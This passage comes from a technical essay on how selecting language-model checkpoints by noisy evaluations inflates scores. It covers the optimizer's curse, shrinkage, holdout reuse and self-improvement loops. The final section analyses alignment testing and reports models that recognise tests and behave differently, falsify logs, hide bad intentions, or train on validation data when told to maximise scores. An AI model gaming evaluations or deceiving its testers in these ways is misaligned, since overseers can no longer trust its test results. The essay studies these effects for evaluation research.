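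Nobody can apply the rule directly to a language model, because the situations would include every possible piece of text. Developers also have no established way to find θ, the largest possible angle between a learned reward and what people want. If they set θ too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if they set it too high, training stops while the model is still improving.

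## Why the best-scoring checkpoint looks better than it is

A checkpoint is more likely to come first if the test happens to contain questions that suit it, so the winner tends to score higher on those questions than it would on new ones. This effect, called selection optimism, can arise with any noisy signal. It accounted for nearly all of the apparent gain that Chang and colleagues measured.

### Why the winner's luck doesn't average out

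A checkpoint's measured score is its true quality plus an error. On a fair test, the error averages zero for any checkpoint chosen before the test, but not for the checkpoint that scores highest. That checkpoint scores at least as high as the truly best one, and its true quality is no higher, so its error must be at least as large. The truly best checkpoint's error averages zero, because which checkpoint is truly best doesn't depend on the test. The top scorer's error therefore averages more than zero, unless the truly best checkpoint always scores highest.

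Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives the proof, which doesn't require the errors to be independent or to follow any particular distribution.

The size of the effect depends on how many checkpoints compete. If they are all equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner's score is too high by κ standard deviations of the noise on average. Here κ is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution:

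| Checkpoints (k) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 |

If some checkpoints really are better than others, the winner deserves part of its lead. Let σ be the standard deviation of the measured scores, and h² the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality. If quality and noise are both normally distributed, a fraction h² of any measured lead is real on average. (The same fraction gave the true gain from a noisy reward in Gao and colleagues' example.) The winner's expected lead over the average checkpoint then divides as follows:

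measured lead = σκ

real lead = h²σκ

selection optimism = (1 − h²)σκ

### Twenty checkpoints and 400 questions

Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints on the same 400 questions, each marked right or wrong, and any two checkpoints get different marks on 40 of them (10%). For two equally good checkpoints, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √40/400, or 1.58 percentage points. This includes noise from both checkpoints, so the noise specific to each one is 1.58/√2, or about 1.12 points.

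If true quality also varies between checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the total variance is 1.12² + 1² = 2.25, so σ is 1.5 points and h² is 0.44. The table shows the winner's average lead in each case and what would change with 4,000 questions.

| Questions | Spread of true quality | Noise | Measured lead | Real lead | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.1 | 0 | 2.1 |
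| 400 | 1 | 1.12 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.35 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

When checkpoints differ in true quality, testing them on more questions reduces the best-scoring checkpoint's measured lead from 2.8 to 2.0 points but increases its real lead from 1.2 to 1.8.

The example treats the 20 checkpoints as independent draws. But neighbouring checkpoints have similar quality and answer most questions the same way, so their scores also share much of the same random error. Twenty checkpoints may therefore inflate the best score only as much as five or ten independent ones would, which means a smaller κ. In an example from Smith and Winkler's paper, two equally good options each have an even chance of looking too good or too bad by the same amount. If their errors are independent, at least one looks too good 75% of the time. If their errors always match,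 this happens only 50% of the time, and the score of the chosen option is no longer too high on average.

Large real differences between options also reduce the optimism, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, recalculated it for three options with equally spaced true values. When the spacing equals one standard deviation of the noise, the winner's score is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average, rather than the 0.22 originally reported. For three equal options, the figure is 0.85.

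Some errors affect all the checkpoints equally. If the 400 questions happen to be easy, every score will be too high. At 60% accuracy, a single score has a standard error of about 2.4 points. This combines 1.12 points of noise specific to the checkpoint with about 2.2 points of shared error, whose squares add to give the square of the total. The shared error cancels when the developer compares checkpoints, so it doesn't affect which one wins, but it remains in the score the developer reports.

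### Shrinking the winner's score

The formula suggests a correction, called shrinkage, which moves each score towards the average:

estimated quality = average + h² × (score − average)

If the average checkpoint scores 60% and the winner 62.8%, the winner's estimated quality is 61.2%. Smith and Winkler recommended a general version of this adjustment. It starts with a probability distribution for the true values and updates it using the measurements. If that distribution is right, choosing by the updated estimates removes the optimism on average. Ben-Haim asks where such a distribution would come from.

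A developer can estimate h² for a training run by comparing the variance of the scores with the variance expected from noise. But 20 scores give only a rough estimate. If the true σ is 1.5 points, estimates from 1.26 to 1.74 would be unsurprising, and these would give an h² between 0.2 and 0.6. The best-scoring checkpoint's 2.8-point lead would then shrink to between 0.6 and 1.6 points.

Shrinkage needs no extra testing, but it doesn't change the choice if all the scores are equally noisy. It can change the choice when some checkpoints have been tested on more questions than others. For example, a lead of 2.2 points on 4,000 questions shrinks to about 2.0, while a lead of 2.8 points on 400 questions shrinks to less than that. If scores rise or fall steadily during the run, the developer should shrink them towards a fitted curve, because shrinking towards the overall average would undervalue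 the checkpoints in the better part of the run.

### Making the choice less noisy

In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) argue that when a score is used to choose a model, low noise is at least as important as low bias. When they chose a classifier's settings using 256 examples instead of 64, the choices clustered more closely around the true best settings, and fewer were poor.

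Having more options can lead to a worse choice. One study compared a simple classifier on 13 datasets with a flexible version that had a separate adjustable scale for each input. The flexible version could reproduce the simple one exactly, so with perfect tuning it would have been at least as good. But it made more errors on test data for most of the datasets. On one medical dataset, it had a better selection score than the simple version but a higher test error, 22.8% compared with 16.7%. The risk is smaller when choosing among a few dozen checkpoints from one run, because there are fewer options and neighbouring checkpoints are similar.

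A developer can reduce noise without adding questions if they smooth the scores, replacing each one with the average of that checkpoint's score and its neighbours' scores. Averaging three scores with independent errors would cut the noise from 1.12 to 0.65 points, though the cut is smaller if neighbours' errors tend to go in the same direction. Heineman and colleagues found that averaging over checkpoints consistently made small models better predictors of large ones, but they were comparing training data rather than choosing a checkpoint. Smoothing also hides narrow peaks. If one checkpoint is truly 3 points better than all the others, it and its two neighbours will each appear 1 point better, and the developer can't tell which of the three to keep.

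Paired comparisons reduce noise by giving every checkpoint the same questions and looking only at those where the marks differ. In the example, the standard error of a difference is 1.6 points. If each checkpoint had a separate set of 400 questions, the standard error would be 3.5 points. Matching the paired result would then take nearly five times as many questions. The developer has to store every answer, and can't make this comparison with a published model whose individual answers aren't available.

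Pairing doesn't remove selection optimism, however. Suppose all 20 checkpoints are equally good, and the developer uses an ordinary 95% test to compare one of the first 19 with the final one. The test will wrongly show the earlier checkpoint to be better 2.5% of the time if the developer chose it before seeing the scores, but about 20% of the time if the developer chose it because it scored highest of the 19.

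A more cautious method is the one-standard-error rule, which statisticians use to choose among models of different complexity. They pick the simplest model whose score is within one standard error of the best. Checkpoints from one run are equally complex, so the developer needs another way to choose among those within that range, and should decide on it before seeing the scores. The developer could prefer the final checkpoint, or the earliest one that qualifies if late training is likely to do harm.

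In the example, the relevant standard error is the 1.6 points for a paired difference. If the best checkpoint scores 62.8%, the developer keeps the final one as long as it scores at least 61.2%. This sometimes gives up a real improvement, but since only 44% of a measured gap is real on average, the expected loss is at most about 0.7 points.

### Testing the winner on fresh questions

Sample splitting removes the bias from the reported score by using one set of questions to select a checkpoint and another to report its score. This leaves less data for both selection and reporting. If the developer in the example uses 200 questions for each, the winner's expected real lead falls from 1.2 to 1.0 points, and the standard error of its measured lead over the final checkpoint is 2.2 points. The estimate is unbiased but too noisy to show whether the winner is better than the final checkpoint. With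 4,000 questions, splitting reduces the expected real lead by only about 0.1 points, and the standard error is 0.7 points.

The split is necessary even if the selection method doesn't use the correct answers. Chang and colleagues applied it when selecting by agreement among checkpoints, because that method still uses information from the questions.

In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, Jia (2026) split the test scenes when choosing a checkpoint of a model that controls a simulated robot arm. The table shows how many of 36 trials succeeded.

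| Checkpoint | Selection scenes | Held-out scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Step 6,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Step 8,000 (chosen) | 24 | 18 |
| Step 10,000 | 20 | 21 |

The chosen checkpoint lost its whole advantage on the held-out scenes. The training data included recordings from the selection scenes, which could also have inflated scores there, but the other two checkpoints had trained on the same recordings and did no worse on the held-out scenes. Luck is therefore a likely explanation, especially with so few trials. Jia chose the checkpoint before running the held-out trials and reported its 18 successes. Switching to step 10,000 after seeing its 21 successes would have been a new choice based on those trials, so that score would have been biased upward too.

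When data is scarce, a developer can divide it several ways and repeat the whole selection each time. This takes more computing, and it measures how well the selection method works rather than how good one checkpoint is. Cawley and Talbot tested a common shortcut: choosing a model's settings once using all the data, then dividing the data only to measure the error. On all 13 datasets, the shortcut made the error look 0.02 to 1.2 percentage points lower than repeating the selection did. On several datasets, the gap was as large as the typical difference between competing algorithms.

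### Peaks in a study of generated training data

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) report both an early peak and selection optimism. They looked for fine-tuning datasets that seem ordinary but give a model an unexpected behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. In one method, they used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to rewrite answers to online questions. The reward was a proxy score for how strongly the rewritten answers would push another model towards the behaviour.

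They trained this generator for 100 steps for each of eight behaviours. Every ten steps, they had it produce three datasets of 150 examples and fine-tuned a fresh model on each. They then used a language model to score how clearly each fine-tuned model showed the behaviour, from 0 to 1. They kept the generator checkpoint with the highest average score.

The proxy score increased in all eight runs, but the judged score peaked between steps 20 and 50 in seven of them and at step 90 in the other. For one behaviour, a preference for academic careers, the judged score fell from 0.163 at its peak to 0.077 at step 100.

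In every run, the score at step 100 was below the peak, but noise alone would usually produce this. The timing of the peaks is better evidence that they are real. If they were only noise, the chance of at least seven out of eight falling between steps 20 and 50 would be under 1%. That figure is somewhat too low, because the range was chosen based on the results, but an early peak is probably real in most of the runs.

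The peak scores were too high, however. When Ye and colleagues drew 256 new datasets from each chosen checkpoint, the average score for all eight behaviours was lower than the score that had led them to choose the checkpoint. If the original scores had been unbiased, the chance of all eight falling would have been about 1 in 256. They attribute the drop to the small number of datasets used for each original score.

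Keeping everything above a threshold also favours lucky results. In a follow-up, the researchers took 540 datasets that had passed a strict test for their intended behaviour and fine-tuned a new model on each. Only 66% passed again, and the failures were mostly datasets with low scores the first time. In the original study, a stronger judge had re-graded the candidates before the final selection, but it graded the same stored answers, so it could correct the first judge's mistakes without revealing whether a score came from a lucky fine-tuning run.

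Whether luck in training counts as noise depends on how the developer will use the result. If they release the chosen checkpoint, they keep any advantage it gained by chance during training, so testing it on new questions is enough. A developer who plans to stop future runs at the same step needs to test that step in at least one new run.

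## Reusing one evaluation set for many decisions

Developers usually pick a checkpoint, change the data or the learning rate, train again and test the new checkpoints on the same questions. The new training recipe then depends partly on luck in the first round of scores, so its checkpoints may already suit those questions. Corrections for the inflated score of a single chosen checkpoint don't account for this, because they are designed for checkpoints that the questions didn't influence.

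### How small leaks add up

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show the effect of reusing a holdout set when there is nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random numbers as features and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new examples.

They then followed a common routine, keeping only the features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. They took the 500 of these with the strongest training correlations and predicted each label by a vote among them. The resulting classifier got over 63% of the test examples right.

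A typical feature that passes the check points to the right label on only about 50.6% of the test examples, because the routine keeps only features that by chance favour the right label. But the combined vote of 500 such features is enough to reach 63%. A developer who tries many small changes to a training recipe and combines the ones that raised the score is doing something similar, though usually with far fewer changes.

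### An upper limit on the optimism

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a limit that depends on how much the choices reveal about the scores. If every item's score lies between 0 and 1, the average optimism is at most

√(I / (2n))

Here n is the number of items, and I is the mutual information, in nats, between the choices and the measured scores. If the developer fixes the choice in advance, I is zero. For a choice among 20 checkpoints, I is at most ln 20, or about 3.0.

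With 400 items, the optimism from one such choice is at most √(3.0/800), or about 6 points. If the developer goes through ten rounds, with each recipe depending on the earlier choices, the mutual information (I) can reach 30 nats, which raises the limit to about 19 points. The limit grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds doubles it.

These are worst cases. In the earlier example of 20 equally good checkpoints and 400 questions, one choice caused about 2 points of optimism. The limit assumes the most noise that 400 questions can produce, a standard deviation of 2.5 points. In the example, the noise specific to each checkpoint was only 1.12 points because the checkpoints agreed on most questions.

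The limit is also lower when one checkpoint is clearly the best. Suppose one checkpoint would come first on 90% of fresh question sets, and the other 19 are equally likely to win the rest. Knowing which one won then gives little information about the noise, so I is at most 0.62 nats and the limit falls from 6 points to 2.8. When Russo and Zou simulated a choice among 1,000 options, the bias also shrank as the best option's lead over the others grew.

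The limit applies to the average over many repetitions. A later version of *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) points out that this approach doesn't guarantee that any particular result is probably close to the truth.

### Programs that release less of the test

One defence is to put the evaluation set behind a program that releases very little about it. The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues needs two sets of items, an open one that developers use freely and a locked one that only the program can read. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, handles each model as follows:

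1. It calculates the model's average score on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the open score. It adds random noise to the threshold.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the locked score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Developers can calculate the open score themselves, so all they learn from the second step is that the two scores roughly agree. The noise hides the influence of any single locked item. Developers can therefore check a very large number of models, as long as few of them overfit the open set.

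In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, although the accuracy it reported could be wrong by up to 4 points. When the researchers gave 20 features a real connection to the label, Thresholdout still found a good classifier. However, these experiments used looser settings than the proof requires. The theorem requires about 55 million locked items to answer 100 queries to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten.

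In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) propose a simpler algorithm for competitions in which teams submit models repeatedly. It stores each team's best score so far. If a new model beats that score by more than a set step, say 1 point, the algorithm releases the new score, rounded to the nearest point. Otherwise it repeats the old one. A team can't tell whether a failed model was slightly better or much worse, so it can't accumulate small gains that are due to luck.

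With a step of 1 point, a score can improve only about 100 times, however many models the team submits. A short list of those improvements therefore contains everything the team has learned, which limits how closely later models can fit the items. In the worst case, the error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the organiser releases every score, the error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

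The Ladder ranked submissions from a real Kaggle competition almost the same way as the ordinary leaderboard did. But the Ladder still leaks some information, and *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that exploits the best scores it releases. The paper suggests releasing an estimate from randomly resampled items instead. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten teams with separate accounts would need about ten times as many items as one team.

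A developer who submits checkpoints to the Ladder in order learns which is the best so far, but can't tell from its output whether performance declined or levelled off after the peak.

### Loops that rewrite their own prompts

Hu and Tang (2026) measured how overestimates of performance grow over repeated choices in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Their loops edit a model's instructions, not its weights, but like checkpoint selection, they test several candidates on a small set and keep the best.

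In each of 20 rounds, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 or 7 billion weights received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. A greedy loop adopted the best version if it beat the current instruction on the selection set, which stayed the same in every round. The mistakes came from other questions, so information about the selection items could affect the instruction only through the choice of which version to keep.

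The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (grade-school maths). Hu and Tang fixed the design and hypotheses before the first run. In the table, optimism is the final selection score minus accuracy on 600 held-out items, and real gain is the improvement in held-out accuracy. Both are in percentage points, averaged over eight runs.

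| Task and model size | Optimism: 16 items | 64 items | 256 items | Real gain: 16 items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

The loops overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly. More items also led to better instructions on TREC but had no clear benefit on GSM8K.

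Most of the optimism appeared early. With 16 items, optimism relative to the starting instruction averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20. Hu and Tang suggest that its growth slowed because of what they call lock-in. An instruction that won partly by luck has an inflated score, and later versions must beat that score on the same items. This would block some harmful changes, but it might also block real improvements. They didn't test this explanation directly.

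These results also show that the information limit can be very loose. Each round is a choice among five options, including no change, so 20 rounds carry at most 20 × ln 5, or about 32 nats, of information. With 256 items, the limit allows 25 points of optimism, at least five times what the loops showed. With 16 items, it allows 100 points, so it doesn't rule out any amount of optimism.

Stricter rules for accepting a new instruction didn't help over whole runs. Hu and Tang tried three with 16 items:

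- A significance test at the 5% level accepted only three new instructions in 16 runs on TREC. The loops ended 7.4 points below the greedy ones with the smaller model and 12.3 below with the larger.
- Another rule chose the best version on half the items and adopted it only if it also won on the other half. Across all the tasks, it ended 1.6 points below greedy choice, with a standard error of 1.2.
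- A shrinkage rule estimated each version's real effect using results from a pilot run. It ended 2.1 points below greedy choice, with an interval from −4.3 to 0.1.

On TREC, being cautious meant missing large, real gains from the early rewrites, because 16 items are too few to distinguish those gains from luck.

Almost all the reported progress could be false when little was left to gain. Runs with Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, started from an already good instruction and used 16 selection items. Across the four runs planned for each task, the reported gains averaged 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. When GEPA, a published prompt optimiser, started from its own best program, the reported gains were 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

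Scoring on a small set of unused items removes the bias from the reported gain. Hu and Tang scored only the starting instruction and a late instruction on 64 such items. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 items had already used. The typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as the average real gain. Measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

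### Why heavily used benchmarks still work

Researchers have tested models on the same public benchmarks for years, with less harm than these loops might suggest. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reviews the evidence. Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. This suggests that the new images were harder, since overfitting would have lowered some models' accuracy more than others'. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and final rankings in over 100 Kaggle competitions and found little substantial overfitting.

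Choosing a checkpoint using the same data used to report results is common. One official PyTorch example keeps the checkpoint that scores best on ImageNet's validation images, which researchers often use as a test set. To measure the effect of such choices, Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models. For each of eight network designs on each of five benchmarks, they ran 30 repetitions, training 30 models with random settings each time. In each repetition, they chose one model using a validation set and one using the test set, then compared the two on the test set.

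Choosing models on the test set raised the average score by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, where the settings included the number of training steps. On the other four benchmarks, the increase was mostly around 1 point. In almost half of the CIFAR-10 repetitions, both selection methods gave the same model. The ranking of the eight designs stayed the same on three benchmarks, and two adjacent designs swapped places on each of the other two.

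The study shows that rankings can stay the same if everybody tunes on the test set in the same way. The comparison is still unfair if only one method is tuned on it. The experiment is also closer to a single choice among 30 models than to months of development, because no setting depended on an earlier score.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) studied searches in which later attempts depended on earlier scores. Agents running on Claude Opus developed models for eight tasks, with up to several hundred attempts each. The validation sets were large, with 5,000 to 50,000 examples for most tasks. Validation and held-out scores stayed close throughout.

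Their explanation is that a successful strategy can be described briefly. An expert can learn most of what matters from a few words about the network's size, the optimiser and the batch size, and a message that short can contain little information about thousands of validation examples. To test this, a second agent described the strategy behind each new best model in at most 32 tokens. A third agent, with the training data but no access to the validation set or the original code, tried to reproduce the result from that description. It came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, for 38 of 41 models.

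In other runs, the searching agent learned only whether each model beat the best so far, which is a one-bit version of the Ladder. Its models did at least as well on held-out data in all eight tasks.

When the researchers gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, the agents overfitted and often trained on those examples. For 38 of 102 models, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. The reproducing agent, now given descriptions of up to 128 tokens, matched none of these 38 models and 58 of the other 64.

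The experiments support the explanation better than the formal guarantee does. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a 32-token message can carry about 380 nats, so with 5,000 examples the guarantee still allows a score to be about 20 points too high. Real descriptions use only a small fraction of the possible messages, but Bertran and colleagues have no good way to measure that fraction.

### When reuse does harm

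Much of the difference between these studies comes from the number of items. Going from 16 items to 256 cuts the noise to a quarter, but the optimism in Hu and Tang's loops fell by a factor of 4 to 13. Optimism can fall faster than the noise because, with less noise, real differences decide more of the choices.

The size of the real differences matters too. In the study by Fregonara and colleagues, one group of settings was often good enough to win on both sets. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round were improvements. Late tuning of a good training recipe probably resembles those later rounds, since the remaining gains are small and the noise is as large as before.

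Reusing an evaluation set to compare similar models, such as neighbouring checkpoints from one run, also causes less overfitting to that set than comparing different models. Mania and colleagues argued in 2019 that similarity protects public benchmarks in the same way, because researchers' models often give nearly the same answers. This protection is weaker when the checkpoints come from ten different recipes.

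The kind of feedback may matter more than the number of tests. One score per model leaks information about the test slowly, but a developer who reads the failed questions and writes similar training examples puts that information directly into the weights, much as the agents did when they trained on validation examples. Taking the failures from a separate set, as Hu and Tang did, avoids this.

A developer who tests ten runs of 20 checkpoints on 400 questions is closer to the loops with 256 items than to those with 16, so a few points of optimism would be unsurprising. That much optimism could create an apparent two-point improvement, though it couldn't hide a ten-point collapse.

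### Estimating performance after the search

SIREN, a method from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, estimates performance once a search has ended. They designed it for prompts and programs, but the same calculation would work for checkpoints. The developer freezes a shortlist and collects items that the search never used. SIREN splits these items at random into two halves. On the first half, it gives each candidate a weight proportional to

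exp(s/τ)

where s is the candidate's score, from 0 to 1, and a smaller τ favours the leader more strongly. It then scores the candidates on the second half and takes the weighted average. It repeats this over ten splits, averages the results, and calculates a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the items.

The result estimates how well the shortlist and the weighting rule together will perform on new data, not how well the one candidate that happened to win will perform. The weights change smoothly because a rule that picks a single winner can jump between nearly tied candidates. In simulations with near ties, the confidence intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time with a single-winner rule, and at least 93.7% of the time with smooth weights.

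Xu and colleagues tested 11 language models on maths and law questions with two search methods. On the items used to choose it, the winner scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of that value. But they calculated the reference value by applying SIREN's own rule to 100,000 splits of the same scores, so this agreement mainly shows that ten splits are enough to approximate the result from 100,000.

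Much of the winner's lead over the reference may be real rather than optimism. The researchers set τ to 1, which gives candidates scoring 60% and 70% weights of 47.5% and 52.5%. The reference is therefore close to the average of the whole shortlist, and a well-chosen winner should beat it. When the researchers chose a single winner on one half of the items and tested it on the other, it still scored 0.1 to 2.3 points above the reference. The gap between the two winner-based scores is a better guide to the optimism. It was 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four combinations of subject and search method.

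A developer who plans to release one checkpoint would need a much smaller τ. At τ = 0.01, the better of two candidates gets 95% of the weight if it leads by 3 points.

SIREN can't correct for a search that has already used the same items. Candidates that survived earlier tests on those items may suit both halves by chance, so their scores can still be inflated when the developer chooses on one half and tests on the other. If the developer changes the recipe after seeing SIREN's result, those items become part of the search, and the next estimate needs new ones.

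## Choosing checkpoints by honesty and alignment tests

Retesting with fresh questions from the same test can correct for luck, but it can't show whether good behaviour on the test will carry over elsewhere, which is the main worry with honesty and alignment. A model is aligned if it does what its developers intend, even when nobody is checking. A misaligned model may pass because the test leaves out the situations in which it misbehaves, or because the model detects that it is being tested and acts differently.

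### Selecting with a test or training on it

Developers can use an alignment test to reject bad models, or they can add it to the training reward. These two uses can have very different results, even though training on the test may look like a stronger version of selection.

Suppose a developer has a long list of training ideas, a tenth of which produce an aligned model, and a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it at the end of training. If the model fails, the developer discards it and tries again until one passes. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones would pass, and so would 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has an even chance of being aligned.

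Now suppose the developer adds a term to the training loss that penalises failing the test. If the test is easy to fool, a small change in the weights can make a misaligned model pass, and training will probably make that change. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%. This is a guess about training, whereas the 50% chance under selection follows from the assumptions.

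Bayes' rule covers both cases:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before · P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned)

If aligned models are nine times as likely as misaligned ones to pass a test, selecting a model that passes turns 1-to-9 odds of alignment into even odds. If training on the test makes every model pass, this ratio falls to 1 and a pass is no evidence of alignment. Selection also achieves little when good ideas are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance of alignment to about 2%. Combining tests with independent errors would help because their ratios multiply, so two tests with a ratio of 3 provide as much evidence as one with a ratio of 9.

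Training on a test may improve the odds that a model is aligned to begin with. Suppose that rewarding honest answers early, while the model is too weak to fake them, makes 60% of models aligned. That is better than the 50% from selection, even if every finished model passes the test. Training on a bad test can lower these odds. For example, a test that penalises admitting mistakes may favour a misaligned model that never admits any.

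Selection is also expensive. Only 18% of models pass in the first example, so finding one that passes takes five or six complete training runs on average. A developer who can afford only one run can't select and must rely on the starting odds. With several cheap trial runs, a developer may benefit more from using the test to learn which ideas are bad than from using it to select a model.

### From separate ideas to checkpoints of one run

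The calculation assumes that one idea's failure is no evidence about the next. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first model fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out and the second model's chance is 10% again. After two failures and a pass, the chance is about 1%. A developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass, so the earlier failures are part of the evidence.

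Checkpoints from one run are closer to this second case, because they share the same data, reward and random seed. Suppose the 20 checkpoints are either all aligned or all misaligned, again with a 10% chance that they are aligned. If the test's errors are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 misaligned checkpoints will pass. Finding one that passes therefore raises the chance of alignment only from 10% to 11%. Counting the passes would be much more informative, since about 18 of the 20 would pass if they were aligned, but only about 2 if they were misaligned.

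But the errors probably aren't independent. If the test has no questions about the situations in which this model misbehaves, all 20 checkpoints will pass for the same reason. The chance of alignment is then 50% however many checkpoints the developer tests.

Selecting checkpoints by test is more useful when the behaviour changes during the run and the test can detect the change. In the bug-reporting run where honesty collapsed by step 20, a direct test of honesty would have shown that an earlier checkpoint was more honest. But selection doesn't help if training never produced a good checkpoint.

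### How much pressure selection applies

Choosing one of 20 checkpoints can make a rare fault that fools the test at most 20 times as likely as in a checkpoint picked at random from the run, since the choice carries at most about 3 nats (ln 20) of information. If a random checkpoint has a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a fault, the chosen one has at most a 1 in 500 chance.

Training has no comparable limit. If each training step raised the odds of the fault by 0.5%, 2,000 steps would multiply them by about 21,000, from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 2 to 1. Each step also uses the score to adjust every weight, whereas selecting a checkpoint leaves the weights unchanged.

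The advantage of selection shrinks when developers repeat it. If they choose from 20 checkpoints in each of ten rounds and adjust the training recipe after each round, the limit rises from a factor of 20 to 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion. That is a worst case, but a limit that high offers no real protection.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, made a similar criticism of Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude 4. Anthropic ran the same tests on many checkpoints and used the results to guide training. If the company continued until a model passed enough tests, that model might have passed by luck and would still fail similar tests.

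Two of the assessment's co-authors replied that they hadn't worked this way. They kept changing the tests, and one said they hadn't iterated very hard against the assessment. The other acknowledged that they had kept no tests entirely unused until the end, though they relied less on tests that had influenced training. The second also gave a reason to test early snapshots. A model that was hiding bad intentions would probably have slipped up at some point in development, perhaps before it was good at hiding them. The whole series of results is therefore more informative than the final pass, as in the example with 20 checkpoints.

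### Why more questions don't remove the effect of evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. If this makes the model behave better during tests, its scores will be too high on average. Adding questions reduces random error but not this bias, because the model can recognise the new questions as tests too.

Evaluation awareness can change a lot during training, so the bias it causes may not cancel when checkpoints are compared, as it would if it were the same for every checkpoint. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that a model that acts differently on test-like questions can defeat any test of behaviour.

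In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), OpenAI ran alignment tests on its reasoning model o3 during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. The share of tests in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks.

To see what such a change could do to a choice of checkpoint, suppose a model is honest 60% of the time in ordinary use and 95% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the test questions, its score is

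60 + 35a

An early checkpoint that recognises 2% of the questions scores 60.7, and a late one that recognises 20.6% scores 67.2, although the two are equally honest in ordinary use. With a separate set of questions for each checkpoint, the late one would score higher about 83% of the time with 100 questions per set, and almost always with 1,000. Even if the late checkpoint's honesty in ordinary use had fallen to 56%, it would still score about 3 points higher than the early one.

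Recognising a test often didn't improve o3's behaviour, contrary to the assumption in the example. In many of the alignment tests, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed high as the model reasoned more about how people might be grading or monitoring it. Sometimes the model guessed wrongly about what the test rewarded.

A fall in stated awareness is also hard to interpret. In one test, the model chose whether to falsify a log. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2% at the late reinforcement-learning checkpoint to 0.7% in the released o3, and written reasoning about grading or monitoring fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model had become honest for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about the grader.

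### How awareness changes across Olmo 3

Olmo 3's checkpoints are public, so outside researchers can follow evaluation awareness from one training stage to the next. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it in the models' internal activity and written output.

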